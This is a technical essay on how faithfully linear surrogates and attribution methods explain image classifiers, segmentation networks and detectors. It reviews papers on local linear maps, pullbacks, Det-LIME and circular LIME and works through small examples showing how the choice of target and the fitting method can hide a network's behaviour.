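Similar generated images would be weak evidence that a linear surrogate matches a network. *An exact information theory* proves that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser produces the right power-law spectrum if its filter scales correctly with the noise, leaves a noiseless image unchanged and falls off fast enough at high frequencies. Many different filters meet these conditions, so a surrogate has to match the network's output on the same noisy image.

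### What depth changes in a linear network

A two-layer linear network can compute only what a single linear layer can, but training can lead it to different weights. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) studies a convolution followed by a fully connected layer, with no nonlinearity. The filter is as large as the image and wraps around at the edges. Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) had shown that gradient descent leads linear convolutional networks to use few frequencies, and Pinson and colleagues explain how this happens and which frequencies remain.

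In a network of this kind, the combined weight on a frequency is the product of a weight in each layer. Each weight's gradient contains the other as a factor, so a frequency that already has large weights grows faster. In the simplest case, where classes do not share frequencies, the squared strength $c_j$ of frequency $j$ in the filter follows approximately

$$\frac{dc_j}{dt}\propto c_j\,\phi_j\,(s-a)$$

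Here $\phi_j$ is the strength of the frequency in the pattern that the network has to learn, $s$ is the target and $a$ is what the network has learned so far. Growth stops when $a$ reaches $s$.

Suppose a class pattern consists of two frequencies with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, whose weights start equally small. When $c$ has grown 10,000-fold for the stronger frequency, it has grown only 1,000-fold for the weaker one, because 0.6 is three quarters of 0.8. The network's combined weights then have a ratio of 10 to 1. A single linear layer that starts near zero would reach a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6, or 1.33 to 1. Pinson and colleagues call this effect the dominant frequency bias.

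If the two frequencies always occur together in the data, a one-layer surrogate fitted to the network with a tiny ridge penalty also weights them in the ratio 1.33 to 1. These weights are wrong, even though the surrogate fits almost perfectly. When the weaker frequency occurs alone, the surrogate predicts 36% of the full output, while the network produces 7%. Testing on an image with only one of the two frequencies would reveal this error, but R² on the training distribution would still be near 1.

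Pinson and colleagues also trained two deeper networks on CIFAR-10, each with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. One was linear and the other had ReLU and max pooling. They measured how strongly each network's predictions correlate with the main patterns in the class averages. The correlations levelled off at the same values in both networks, though later in the nonlinear one. The nonlinear network still had a lower loss.

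A least-squares linear surrogate depends on the network only through its average output and the correlations between its output and the pixels. Two networks that match on both have the same surrogate, even if one is more accurate. As far as Pinson and colleagues' measurements capture those correlations, a linear surrogate fitted to the ReLU network would miss whatever made that network better.

### A separate linear map for each image

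While an image's pattern of open ReLUs (which pass their values on) and closed ones (which return zero) stays the same, the network equals its local linear map:

$$y = Fx + r$$

The matrix $F$ contains the weights, and the vector $r$ collects the effects of all the biases. Both depend on the image that set the pattern.

In the four-region network, every ReLU is open when the strip is intact. The first layer then gives $x_1+x_2-1$, $x_2+x_3-1$ and $x_3+x_4-1$, and the second layer combines these into

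$$f = x_1+3x_2+3x_3+x_4-6$$

At the intact strip this is 8 − 6 = 2, as it should be. It also predicts that masking region 2 lowers the output by 3, but the actual drop is 2 because the activation pattern changes as $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0. The output falls three times as fast as $x_2$ until $x_2$ reaches 0.5, where one of the two ReLUs in the second layer switches off. From there the output falls at the same rate as $x_2$, so the total drop is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

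The local linear map is thus exact for a large change in one pixel but fails when regions are masked. With a keep probability of 0.9, its R² is 0.27, while the best additive surrogate reaches 0.92. On uniform masks, its R² is −26.6. The map has no lower bound at zero, so it predicts an output of −6 for a fully masked strip.

### Local maps of trained networks

Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, extracted such maps from large networks without writing out $F$, which would be enormous for a network that outputs an image. They ran a copy of the network whose nonlinear units keep the settings they had when the original processed a given photograph. Feeding the copy a blank image gives $r$. Feeding it a single bright pixel and subtracting $r$ gives a column of $F$, which shows all the output values the pixel affects.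 A backward pass gives a row, which shows all the pixels that affect one output value.

They froze max pooling and instance normalisation as well as ReLU. Frozen max pooling keeps the positions it selected. Instance normalisation rescales each feature map by its own mean and standard deviation, and freezing it fixes those two values. When instance normalisation is frozen, the resulting map is not the gradient, because a gradient also accounts for how the mean and standard deviation change with the image.

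#### Classifiers

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues had expected the weights for the correct class to resemble the object, but the weights did not. Most of the score came from the constant $r$, which contributed on average 78.5% in AlexNet, 85.5% in VGG-19 and 95.0% in DenseNet-161 over 100 ImageNet photographs. They state that this share increases in architectures with better benchmark results, but the fuller figures in their appendix support this only in part. The share was 83.7% for ResNet-34 and 81.1% for the deeper ResNet-152, with standard deviations of 13 to 17 points.

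These shares also depend on which image counts as zero. In the four-region network, the constant contributes −6 to an output of 2. If we code an intact pixel as 0 and a masked one as −1, the same map becomes $x_1+3x_2+3x_3+x_4+2$, and the constant accounts for the whole output at the intact strip. Classifiers often receive pixels with the average colour subtracted, so zero is a mid-tone, and a different zero would divide the score differently. Still, multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding the products can leave out most of the score.

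The researchers traced the constant back to the biases of each layer. In VGG networks, the largest contributions came from the early layers and from those just before the fully connected part, but in versions trained with batch normalisation, they came from the later layers. The researchers also projected these contributions back onto the pixels, which produced images that looked like noise, with positive values next to negative ones. But when they assigned each pixel to the label it contributed to most, the pixels assigned to the predicted label tended to cover the object.

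The evidence for these "pixel votes" consists of example images, one of which shows a weakness of counting votes. After a successful adversarial attack (a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it), the new label had the highest score but few votes. This can happen because a vote records only which label scores highest at a pixel, not by how much.

#### Networks that output images

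In super-resolution, where a network enlarges a small image, the constants were small and the weights easier to interpret. Bicubic interpolation, a standard linear method, uses the same weights whatever the image shows, whereas the weights of EDSR, a deep super-resolution network, followed edges and features such as eyes and noses. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues also found that the input patterns EDSR's local map amplified most were small, fine-grained ripples, which it turned into recognisable pieces of the picture. A single Wiener filter fitted over many images would average away EDSR's adaptation to image content.

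For image translation, the researchers used CycleGAN, which turns photographs into paintings or building façades into labelled diagrams. In the painting network, each output pixel depended on its own surroundings and on a distant area that was the same for every output pixel. They interpret this as copying a texture from one place to everywhere else. In the façade network, single pixels at corners and edges could affect an entire window box in the output.

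They attribute the longest-range weights to instance normalisation, which carries information across the whole image. This is hard to reconcile with their method. If the means and standard deviations are frozen, $F$ omits their dependence on distant pixels, so the long-range weights must come through the convolutions. Normalisation can still affect these weights indirectly, by changing which ReLUs are open.

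### B-cos networks and pullbacks

Some networks are designed so that an input-dependent linear map explains them well. In a B-cos network, which Boehle and colleagues developed, each unit multiplies its usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights:

$$\hat w\cdot x\;\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

Here $\hat w$ is a weight vector of length 1. With $B=2$, a unit outputs the full value of $\hat w^\top x$ if the input points in the same direction as the weights, and half of that value if the angle between them is 60°. A unit responds strongly only if its weights resemble its input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns in the images. The layers need no bias terms, and the output is exactly $W(x)\,x$.

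This map divides up the output exactly, but it does not predict how the output changes. At 60°, $W(x)$ implies that a small step along $\hat w$ raises the output by 0.5 times its length. The step actually raises it by 0.875 times its length, because it also reduces the angle. A ReLU network's local map is also exact for nearby images, whereas $W(x)$ changes as soon as the direction of the input does.

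In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) use the transpose of an ordinary trained network's frozen linear map to carry a class score back to the pixels. They call the result a pullback. For networks with only ReLU and max pooling, the pullback equals the gradient, so they soften it. The network runs forward as usual, but in the backward pass each ReLU multiplies the signal by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far its input was above or below zero.

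The four-region network shows why softening could help. With region 1 masked, two ReLUs have an input of exactly 0, and standard software treats them as closed. The gradient therefore gives region 1 a weight of 0, although restoring the region would raise the output by 1. With the default softening, each ReLU counts as half open, and the weight is 0.25. But the softened weights are no longer the local linear map, and they don't reproduce the output.

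Satkiewicz and colleagues compared pullbacks with gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On two convolutional networks, pullbacks did better in 33 of 40 comparisons. Infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts changes in the output, improved the most, falling from 83.3 to 6.0 on ResNet-50. In its usual form, this measure depends on the size of the weights as well as their pattern, so noisy gradients can score badly because they are large. The score of an all-zero explanation would show how much of the improvement is due to size. Results on rank-based measures were more mixed. The implementation also leaves out the contribution of the biases, which Navarrete Michelini and colleagues put at 82% of the score in ResNet-50.

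An earlier version from July 2025, which used the name "excitation pullbacks", made the bolder claim that ReLU networks learn an implicit linear model and that the modified backward pass approximately recovers it. "Linear" here meant linear in a very large set of features derived from paths through the network, not in the pixels. Critics replied that the networks are only locally linear, that much of what is interesting lies in the nonlinearity, and that earlier saliency methods had also produced convincing pictures that proved misleading.

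The criticism seems right to me only if one asks what the claim would let a reader predict.

Almost any function is linear in suitably chosen features. The four-region network, for example, is linear in $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_2x_3x_4$ but not in the regions themselves. A claim that the network has an implicit linear model would need a measured fit to the network's outputs on new images, which sharp pictures do not provide. Following the pullback for ten steps towards "ostrich" produced necks, eyes and beaks in photographs without ostriches, so the resulting pictures show what raises the score rather than what was in the photograph.

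### Summarising many local maps

If every image has its own linear map, there are far too many maps to inspect, but they may have a lot in common. Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to hearing in *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*. They recorded single neurons in the auditory cortex of awake ferrets listening to natural sounds, and trained a convolutional network to predict the neurons' activity. For each moment of sound, they calculated the network's local linear filter, which shows how the predicted activity depends on recent sound at each frequency.

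David, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks describe encoding subspaces of local circuits in auditory cortex*, applied principal component analysis to each neuron's filters to find a small set of patterns whose weighted sums approximate them all. They report that 2 to 10 patterns usually accounted for 90% of the variance. A new model that received only the strengths of these patterns in the sound predicted the neuron's firing nearly as accurately as the full network did.

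The 90% refers to the filters, not to the network's output, and the small model is nonlinear. Its accuracy measures how well it predicts neurons. Two models can predict a noisy neuron equally well and still disagree, so the result does not establish how closely the small model matches the network.

The four-region network allows an exact version of this summary. For pixel values between 0 and 1, all its local maps are built from two filters, (1, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 1), and the whole network equals

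$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2+x_3-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+2x_3+x_4-3)$$

Each filter is (1, 2, 1) at a different position. The two convolutions combine into this same filter if their ReLUs are removed. Two weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU, reproduce the network on every such strip.

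## Networks that output maps: what a single-number target hides

Fitting a weighted sum to a segmentation network requires choosing a scalar target, the rule that reduces the output map to a single number. A 512×512-pixel map contains 262,144 scores per class, and different ways of combining them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same region.

### An object that changes place

Take an image with two regions and an output map with two positions. Region $a$ contains an object, and region $b$ contains background that determines where the network draws the object:

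$$\text{left}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad \text{right}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

If both regions are intact, the object appears on the left. Masking $b$ moves it to the right, and masking $a$ makes it disappear.

An obvious target is the total score over the map. The total is 1 if region $a$ is intact and 0 otherwise, so a surrogate with a weight of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ matches it exactly (R² = 1). Shapley values give the same weights. But the network does use region $b$, which moves the whole object without changing the total.

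Other targets give other weights on the same four masks:

| Target | Constant | Weight of a | Weight of b | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left + right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Left | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| Left − right | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The target with the best fit hides the effect of $b$. If all the fits use the same masks and settings, the weights for a sum are the sums of the separate weights. Region $b$ has a weight of +0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right, so its weight for the sum is zero.

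R² cannot reveal this, because it compares the surrogate with the target and not with the map. A second number can. For a target that adds up the outputs $Y_i$ with fixed weights $t_i$, the share of the map's variance that the target captures is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i t_iY_i\right)}{\sum_i t_i^2\,\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(Y_i)}$$

In this example, the total score accounts for one third of the map's variance, and the difference between left and right accounts for the other two thirds. The perfect fit to the total score therefore explains only one third of that variance.

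### What the usual targets miss

Many explanations of segmentation networks use overlap with the original mask as the target. This is often measured by the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the summed areas of the two masks. In the example, the Dice score is 1 if both regions are intact and 0 otherwise, so $a$ and $b$ each get a weight of 0.5. This target reflects the effect of $b$, but the score is 0 both when the object moves and when it disappears, so the weights don't show whether a region contains the object or determines its position.

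For a detector, which outputs boxes with confidence scores, the simplest target is the highest confidence in the image. Like the total score, this target ignores where the box is. If only boxes that overlap the original one are counted, the target behaves like the Dice score instead.

| Target | Changes it misses |
|---|---|
| Total score over the map | Movement, and gains in one place that offset losses in another |
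| Score summed over the original mask | Anything that appears outside the mask |
| Score at one position | Everything elsewhere |
| Overlap with the original mask | Changes in score that do not cross the threshold, and whether a lost area moved or vanished |
| Highest detection score | The position and number of boxes |
| Score of the matching detection | Other objects, and whether the box moved or lost confidence |

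### What happens inside the decoder

The left output in the example resembles a unit in a U-Net decoder, where a convolution adds fine detail from a skip connection to coarse context from below, and a ReLU follows. If $a$ is the detail and $b$ the context, the bias of −1 and the ReLU turn their sum into the product $ab$. The right output is $a(1-b)$, so both outputs contain an interaction, but their sum is $a$, which contains none. A high R² on a summed target is therefore no evidence that the decoder combines its inputs additively.

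Upsampling can add a pattern that is not in its input. A transposed convolution with a stride of two and the filter (1, 1, 1) turns the uniform coarse strip (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). Away from the ends, every second value is twice its neighbour. Moving the target by one pixel could therefore double or halve the weights of a surrogate fitted to a single output pixel. Later layers can learn to smooth out the pattern, but averaging the target over a small block is an easy precaution.

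#### Position from padding

Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros (zero padding) so that the output keeps the same size. If eight pixels all have the value 1, a zero-padded layer with the filter (1, 1, 1) gives (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2), and a second such layer gives (5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5). The output values depend on the distance from the border even though the input pixels are identical. Each further layer extends this effect one pixel further inward.

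Two papers from 2020 made it widely known that convolutional networks can detect absolute location. Kayhan and van Gemert argued that the networks can exploit it through the image border. Islam and colleagues froze an ordinary ResNet and tried to predict image coordinates from its features. According to *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026), such prediction succeeds whenever the network has zero padding. That paper's drone planner performed about as well without a step that adapts inputs and outputs to each position, which the paper attributes to padding.

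*An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) makes a more direct comparison, of four kinds of padding in a network that predicts how objects will move. When the image input was constant, only zero padding gave good predictions, while reflecting, repeating or wrapping the border pixels failed. With random inputs, all four worked, because values that differ from place to place can identify a position. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) builds the effect into its model of image generation, where patches at an edge or corner draw only on training patches that overlap the border in the same way.

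In a surrogate of a map, the weights around an object near the border may therefore not apply to the same object in the centre. Even if a single filter suits the centre, it may not suit the edges. Masking may also interfere with position, because a region filled with zeros is identical to zero padding in the first layer, so masking the middle of an image can imitate a border there.

### Surrogates for segmentation

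Brioso, Sichili and colleagues compared several targets on one network in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026). They trained nnU-Net, a U-Net that configures itself for each dataset, on 32 whole-body CT scans to outline lymph nodes and the spleen, then explained its predictions on 8 other scans. They masked regions by setting their density to that of air. The regions were whole organs, regular blocks about equally wide in all directions, or such blocks cut along organ borders.

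The study used four targets. The true-positive score adds up the network's scores over voxels (3D pixels) that are in both the original and the new segmentation. The false-positive score penalizes voxels that are only in the new segmentation. Soft Dice combines these two scores, and the fourth target is the ordinary Dice score.

| | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Blocks cut at organ borders |
|---|---|---|---|
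| Number of regions | about 9 | several hundred | several hundred |
| Masked runs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total time | 1 h 2 min | 2 h 32 min | 2 h 3 min |
| Separation, true-positive target | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Separation, Dice target | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Separation, false-positive target | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Separation is the average gap between the scores when regions are removed least important first and when they are removed most important first, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. The regular blocks do best on the first two targets, but Brioso and colleagues warn against concluding much from this. A regular block can cover the spleen itself, and removing the spleen removes it from the segmentation. This effect ranks the blocks well without revealing what else the network uses.

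The name of the false-positive target is misleading. Its formula counts voxels that appear in the segmentation only after masking, so it equals 0 for the intact scan, however many mistakes the network made there. A region with a large weight therefore affects whether masking adds voxels to the segmentation, which may have little to do with the errors a radiologist would want to explain.

The paper's definition of the area over which the scores are summed also conflicts with its results. It defines the area as a part of the original segmentation, where no voxel could count as a false positive, so the false-positive score would always be 0 and Soft Dice would equal the true-positive score. The reported false-positive scores are not 0, so the calculations must have used a larger area, perhaps the box around the selected part. Anyone who publishes such a surrogate should state the formula and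 the exact area.

nnU-Net processes a scan in overlapping patches, and the program reused the stored output for every patch that a mask left untouched. These were 15% of patches for the regular blocks and about 30% for the other two, and the times in the table already reflect this saving. Brioso and colleagues checked R² on held-out masks when they chose the number of runs, but they don't report the values.

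Restricting the masks to relevant anatomy also saves time. In *XAI-CLIP*, Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues (2026) use a model trained on images and text to locate the anatomy, then alter only that area. They apply this method to MedSAM, a transformer, and report up to 60% less running time and explanations that score 44.6% higher on Dice and 96.7% higher on intersection-over-union. If these scores compare the explanation with the organ's outline, part of the gain is automatic, because a method that alters only the organ can hardly highlight anything else.

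De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*, studied networks that receive a few example images with the object outlined and then segment the same kind of object in a new image. The explanation should show which pixels of the examples mattered for a chosen area of the output. In insertion and deletion tests on the example images, most of the standard methods they adapted did no better than a baseline made from a noisy copy of the supplied outlines. An explanation that mainly marks the object needs to beat a plain outline before anyone credits it with information about the network.

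### Surrogates for detection

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) adapted LIME to Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector that finds harbour seals in drone images of Glacier Bay. They matched the boxes in each masked image to the original ones, then combined the scores of all the detected seals to form the surrogate's target. On 76 test images with 132 labelled boxes, 49% of the pixels with medium or high attribution were inside a box, and 92% of the boxes contained the strongest pixel. LayerCAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, scored 68% and 95% on the same measures.

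Zhou and colleagues also covered parts of a seal with a flat background colour, which lowered the detector's confidence by 0.97 on average. Blurring them lowered it by 0.27. They conclude that the detector relies on body contours and not on the surroundings. The claim about contours is plausible, but they altered only superpixels in or right beside the box. They did not test the rest of the scene, so their results do not show that the detector ignores the surroundings.

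The fuller version of the method is in Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*. For each original box, the program finds the best match in the masked image and calculates

$$s=w\cdot\min(p,\,0.95)\cdot(0.7+0.3\,\mathrm{IoU})$$

$p$ is the confidence of the matching box, $w$ is the weight of the seal, and IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box whose overlap is below a minimum contributes nothing. The target is the sum over all seals.

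This target mixes changes in overlap with changes in confidence. If a box keeps a confidence of 0.95 but its overlap drops from 1 to 0.5, and it still counts as a match, the score falls by 15%. The score falls by the same amount if the box stays in place and its confidence drops to 0.81. The sum over seals can also hide effects, as in the two-region example. If masking a patch of ice raises one seal's score and lowers another's, the patch may get a weight near zero.

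The displayed map also hides the weight of any superpixel outside every box, however large, because Det-LIME multiplies each weight by the fraction of the superpixel inside a seal's box and by a factor that shrinks with distance from the box's centre. The paper reports that Det-LIME consistently improves on ordinary LIME in the two localisation measures from the seal study, but these measures reward attribution inside boxes, where the method puts it by construction. In addition, the other LIME variants in the comparison explained only the most confident detection, while Det-LIME explained all detections. To find out whether a detector uses the ice around a seal, a user should look at the surrogate's weights before this multiplication.

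### When a fixed formula follows the network

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studies explanations of networks that predict an angle, a gaze direction or a rotation. The "decoder" here is a fixed formula that converts the network's raw output into the prediction, not a stack of upsampling layers. For example, a gaze network may output a vector of three numbers, which the formula divides by its length to get a direction. Explanations usually target the raw numbers.

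In a small example, a network outputs an arrow with an east and a north coordinate. Region $a$ turns the arrow from north to east, region $b$ doubles its length, and the formula for the predicted direction discards the length. The coordinates are $a(1+b)$ and $(1-a)(1+b)$, and their sum is $1+b$. A linear surrogate of this sum has an R² of 1, a weight of 0 for $a$ and a weight of 1 for $b$. Both weights are wrong as an explanation of the predicted direction, which depends only on $a$.

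#### Null directions and blind points

The weight on $b$ is wrong because length is a null direction, a direction in which the raw output can change without affecting the prediction, at least for small steps. If $z$ is the raw output and $p=z/\lVert z\rVert$ is the prediction, the derivative of the formula is

$$\frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert}\left(I-pp^\top\right)$$

The matrix in brackets removes any change along the arrow and keeps changes that turn it. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that without this step, two networks with identical predictions can get different explanations. Multiplying a network's raw output by a positive factor that varies with the image leaves every predicted direction unchanged but alters the gradient of the target. This scaling leaves the explanation unchanged only if the target's gradient is at right angles to $z$.

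The weight on $a$ is also wrong because a single number can reflect small changes in only one direction at a time. If the predictions lie on a circle or sphere, any smooth target has a highest and a lowest point. It is flat at both, so small changes in the prediction there have no first-order effect on it. For example, suppose a network predicts the time of day as the sine and cosine of an angle that starts at midnight, and the target is their sum. The target is highest at 3:00 and lowest at 15:00, so it barely changes when the prediction moves slightly around either time.

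Using the angle itself as the target avoids blind points but introduces a jump. For a LIME surrogate fitted to the hour, a shift from 23:50 to 0:10 counts as a change of almost 24 hours. In circular LIME, Bin Zaqy and Bent instead fit one surrogate to the sine and one to the cosine, and combine the weights according to the prediction for the intact image.

Circular LIME removes the jump, but not all the effects of the arrow's length. In the arrow example, it gives $a$ a weight of 3 and $b$ a weight of −1, so a quarter of the attribution still goes to a region that never changes the direction. Dividing the coordinates by the length before the fit makes the weight of $b$ 0. It is therefore better to fit the surrogates to the final prediction's coordinates than to the raw output.

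The order of the steps also matters for integrated gradients. In one of the paper's examples, an input that changes only the length gets an attribution of −2.56 if the correction is applied after averaging along the path, but exactly 0 if it is applied at every point before averaging.

#### Tests with a known answer

Bin Zaqy and Bent made images in which the left half determines a direction and the right half only the length of the output. Separate branches of the network process the two halves, so any attribution to the right half is an error. The table gives its share of the attribution:

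| Method | Angle | Direction in space | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the raw output | 50% | 72% | about 25% |
| Circular or spherical LIME | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| Grad-CAM through the formula | 0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Grad-CAM uses gradients to combine a layer's feature maps into a heatmap. The last row had to be close to zero because of how the network was built, so it only confirms the calculation. The error is real, but 72% is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. That figure comes from 30 test images and a network designed to separate the two halves completely. When a single network processed the whole image, the choice of target changed the Grad-CAM result by less than one percentage point. In 35 further runs, the error shrank steadily as the branch for length received more information from the left half.

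#### Tests on photographs

For real tasks, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the prediction moved. On gaze estimation, deleting 10% of the pixels moved the prediction by 6.5° with the corrected Grad-CAM and 4.5° with the usual Grad-CAM, an average gain of 44% over five training runs. The advantage was gone at 70%. On one of the trained networks, covering patches of the image and recording the change did better than either method.

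The gaze network already normalised its output, so the output's length could not have distorted the usual method's results and does not explain the gain. The researchers attribute the gain to the information lost when a direction is reduced to a single number.

A test on object pose supports this. Deletion moved the predicted rotation by 48.9° on average when the target was a single number based on the raw coordinates, and by 49.2° when it was a single number calculated from the final rotation, which has no null-direction problem. When the target kept all the directions in which a rotation can change, deletion moved it by 63.0°. However, the two single-number heatmaps discarded negative values and the third did not, which may explain some of the 14° difference.

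Other results were mixed. With a different pose formula, the corrected Grad-CAM beat the usual version on a ResNet-18, but the result for ResNet-50 was inconclusive, and a corrected LayerCAM was no better than the usual version. When networks predicted the time of day from photographs of plants, the corrected Grad-CAM did better than the usual version on two networks and worse on two. Circular LIME beat LIME on the hour for all four networks, by 0.1 to 0.8 hours, with one trained copy of each network.

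In a pixel-deletion test of six Grad-CAM targets on 100 plant images, the two targets that don't depend on length scored lowest. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but deleting many pixels is a large change, so a target can be correct in principle and still rank pixels poorly for this test.

#### What carries over to segmentation

Upsampling layers have learned weights, so their null directions cannot be derived from a formula in advance, and the percentages above do not cover them. But a segmentation network also ends in a fixed formula, which picks the class with the highest score at each pixel. Adding the same amount to every class score at a pixel does not change this choice, so a target that uses the raw score of one class can credit a region for a change that has no effect. Using the difference between the scores of two competing classes avoids this, because the added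 amount cancels.

The loss from using a single number carries over more directly. A rotation can change in three independent directions, and a map can change in as many as it has positions. A single-number target can't capture all of these directions, even if it respects the final formula. In the two-region example, the total score is a valid property of the map but still misses the movement.

### From the claim to the target

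The claim should determine the target. The total score or the best detection score suits a claim that a region helps the network find an object at all. A claim about the object's position needs a difference between scores at different positions, such as left minus right. A claim about why a patch has the wrong label needs the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, averaged over the patch.

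As with several classes, surrogates for several targets can use the same masked runs if the program saves the output maps. For 2,000 masks and a map of 512×512 pixels, the scores for one class take up about 1 GB at two bytes each. Averaging them over blocks of 16×16 pixels reduces this to 4 MB and also removes most of the upsampling pattern of a U-Net with four upsampling steps. One regression can then fit a surrogate to every block at once, because all blocks have the same mask vectors.

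Each region now has one weight per block. The sum of a region's weights is its effect on the total score, and the sum of their absolute values shows how much it affects the map overall. In the two-region example, both sums are 1 for region $a$, while for region $b$ they are 0 and 1. A large gap between the two sums means the region's effects cancel in the total. Plotting its weights as a map shows where the score rises and where it falls.

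Sampling noise also inflates the absolute sum, since errors in hundreds of small weights add up instead of cancelling. Repeating the fit on a second set of masks helps distinguish this noise from a real shift from right to left, because only a real shift appears in the same blocks both times. Calculating R² on held-out masks for each block is also useful, since an object's interior may fit well while its outline, where the decoder combines detail and context, fits badly.

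## Testing the surrogate's claims on the network itself

The least-squares surrogate of the four-region network has a weight of 0.5 on region 2. This weight predicts how the network's output changes when region 2 is removed, and anyone who can run the network can check it. The tests below start close to the conditions of the fit and gradually move away from them.

| Test | What it can reveal | How failure shows |
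|---|---|---|
| Fresh masks | Weights that depend on which masks the fit happened to use | R² drops, or a region's average effect differs from its weight |
| Single and joint removals | Regions that need or replace each other | The loss differs from the sum of the removed weights |
| Realistic edits | Weights that reflect a reaction to masking | The score barely changes when other plausible content replaces a top region |
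| Other images | A cue that matters in only one photograph | The same edit has no effect elsewhere |
| Retrained copies | Weights that depend on chance in training | The top regions differ between copies |
| Other architectures | A cue that only some networks use | Equally accurate networks have different top regions |

### Fresh masks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a statistical estimate calculated from a finite number of queries to the network. For LIME, the queries are masked images, so another draw of masks would give slightly different weights. R² on held-out masks measures how well the surrogate as a whole fits the network.

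A single weight can be checked separately. When the keep probability is one half, the weight can be compared with the network's average output over the fresh masks that keep the region minus its average over those that remove it. With 1,000 masks, the standard error of this difference is about 0.06 times the standard deviation of the output.

Region 2 passes, because the difference over all 16 masks is exactly 0.5. But this is an average over the eight possible states of the other three regions, and masking region 2 doesn't lower the output by 0.5 in any of them. It lowers the output by 2 in one state, by 1 in two states and by nothing in the other five.

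On fresh masks, the surrogate's output is on average 0.25 too low when regions 2 and 3 are both intact or both masked, and 0.25 too high when only one is intact. This pattern of errors suggests that the two regions interact.

### Removing regions one at a time and together

The surrogate predicts that masking region 2 of the intact strip will lower the output by 0.5, and that masking region 3 afterwards will lower it by another 0.5. In the network itself, masking region 2 lowers the output by 2, and masking region 3 afterwards lowers it no further.

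| Regions removed | Loss predicted by the surrogate | Network's loss | Sum of the network's losses for separate removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |

Rescaling the surrogate does not fix this. Multiplying its weights by four would correct its predictions for all the single removals, but it would then predict a loss of 4 for removing regions 2 and 3 together.

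Removing one region at a time can also understate how much the regions matter. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a face, where covering one eye or the mouth may barely change the score, but covering both changes it a lot. The network that needs only one of two regions behaves the same way. Its surrogate predicts that the score will fall by 0.5 at each removal, but the score stays the same after the first and falls by 1 after the second.

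Such duplicated evidence seems common. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) reports that its method can find several different sets of pixels in most images, each sufficient for the classification. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a model's output. In photographs of many strawberries or a row of monitors, the set tends to cover only one or a few of the objects. Masking any one strawberry may therefore leave the prediction unchanged, even if strawberries are what the model recognises.

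*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes single removal as an estimate of the Shapley value that considers only the otherwise complete image, and calls it unbiased if the removed patch is independent of the rest. Independence is not enough, because even with independent regions, single removals from the intact strip give losses of 1, 2, 2 and 1, three times the Shapley values. The losses would equal the Shapley values if the regions did not interact.

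Another useful test is to keep only the top regions and mask everything else. With only regions 2 and 3 intact, the surrogate predicts an output of 0.5, but the network outputs 0 because it needs three neighbouring regions.

These tests take little compute. Removing the five highest-weighted regions of a photograph, one at a time and then in every pair, takes 15 runs. Removing random regions of similar size provides a baseline, which matters because some networks react strongly to any mask.

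*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), the paper that introduced BagNets, compared the effects of removing image patches singly and jointly on trained networks. It divided each photograph into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, first one patch at a time and then all at once. It correlated the sum of the individual changes in class score with the change from replacing all the patches together. VGG-16 showed few interactions between patches more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

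This suggests that a weighted sum over large regions suits VGG-16 better than it suits a deeper network. However, the masked patches were never neighbours, and interactions seem most likely between neighbouring patches. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be perfect even if the joint change were always half the sum.

### Realistic edits

In the wolf and husky example, LIME highlighted the snow. Covering the snow with grey tests how the classifier responds to grey, so placing the same wolf in a meadow is a more direct test of whether the classifier relies on the snow.

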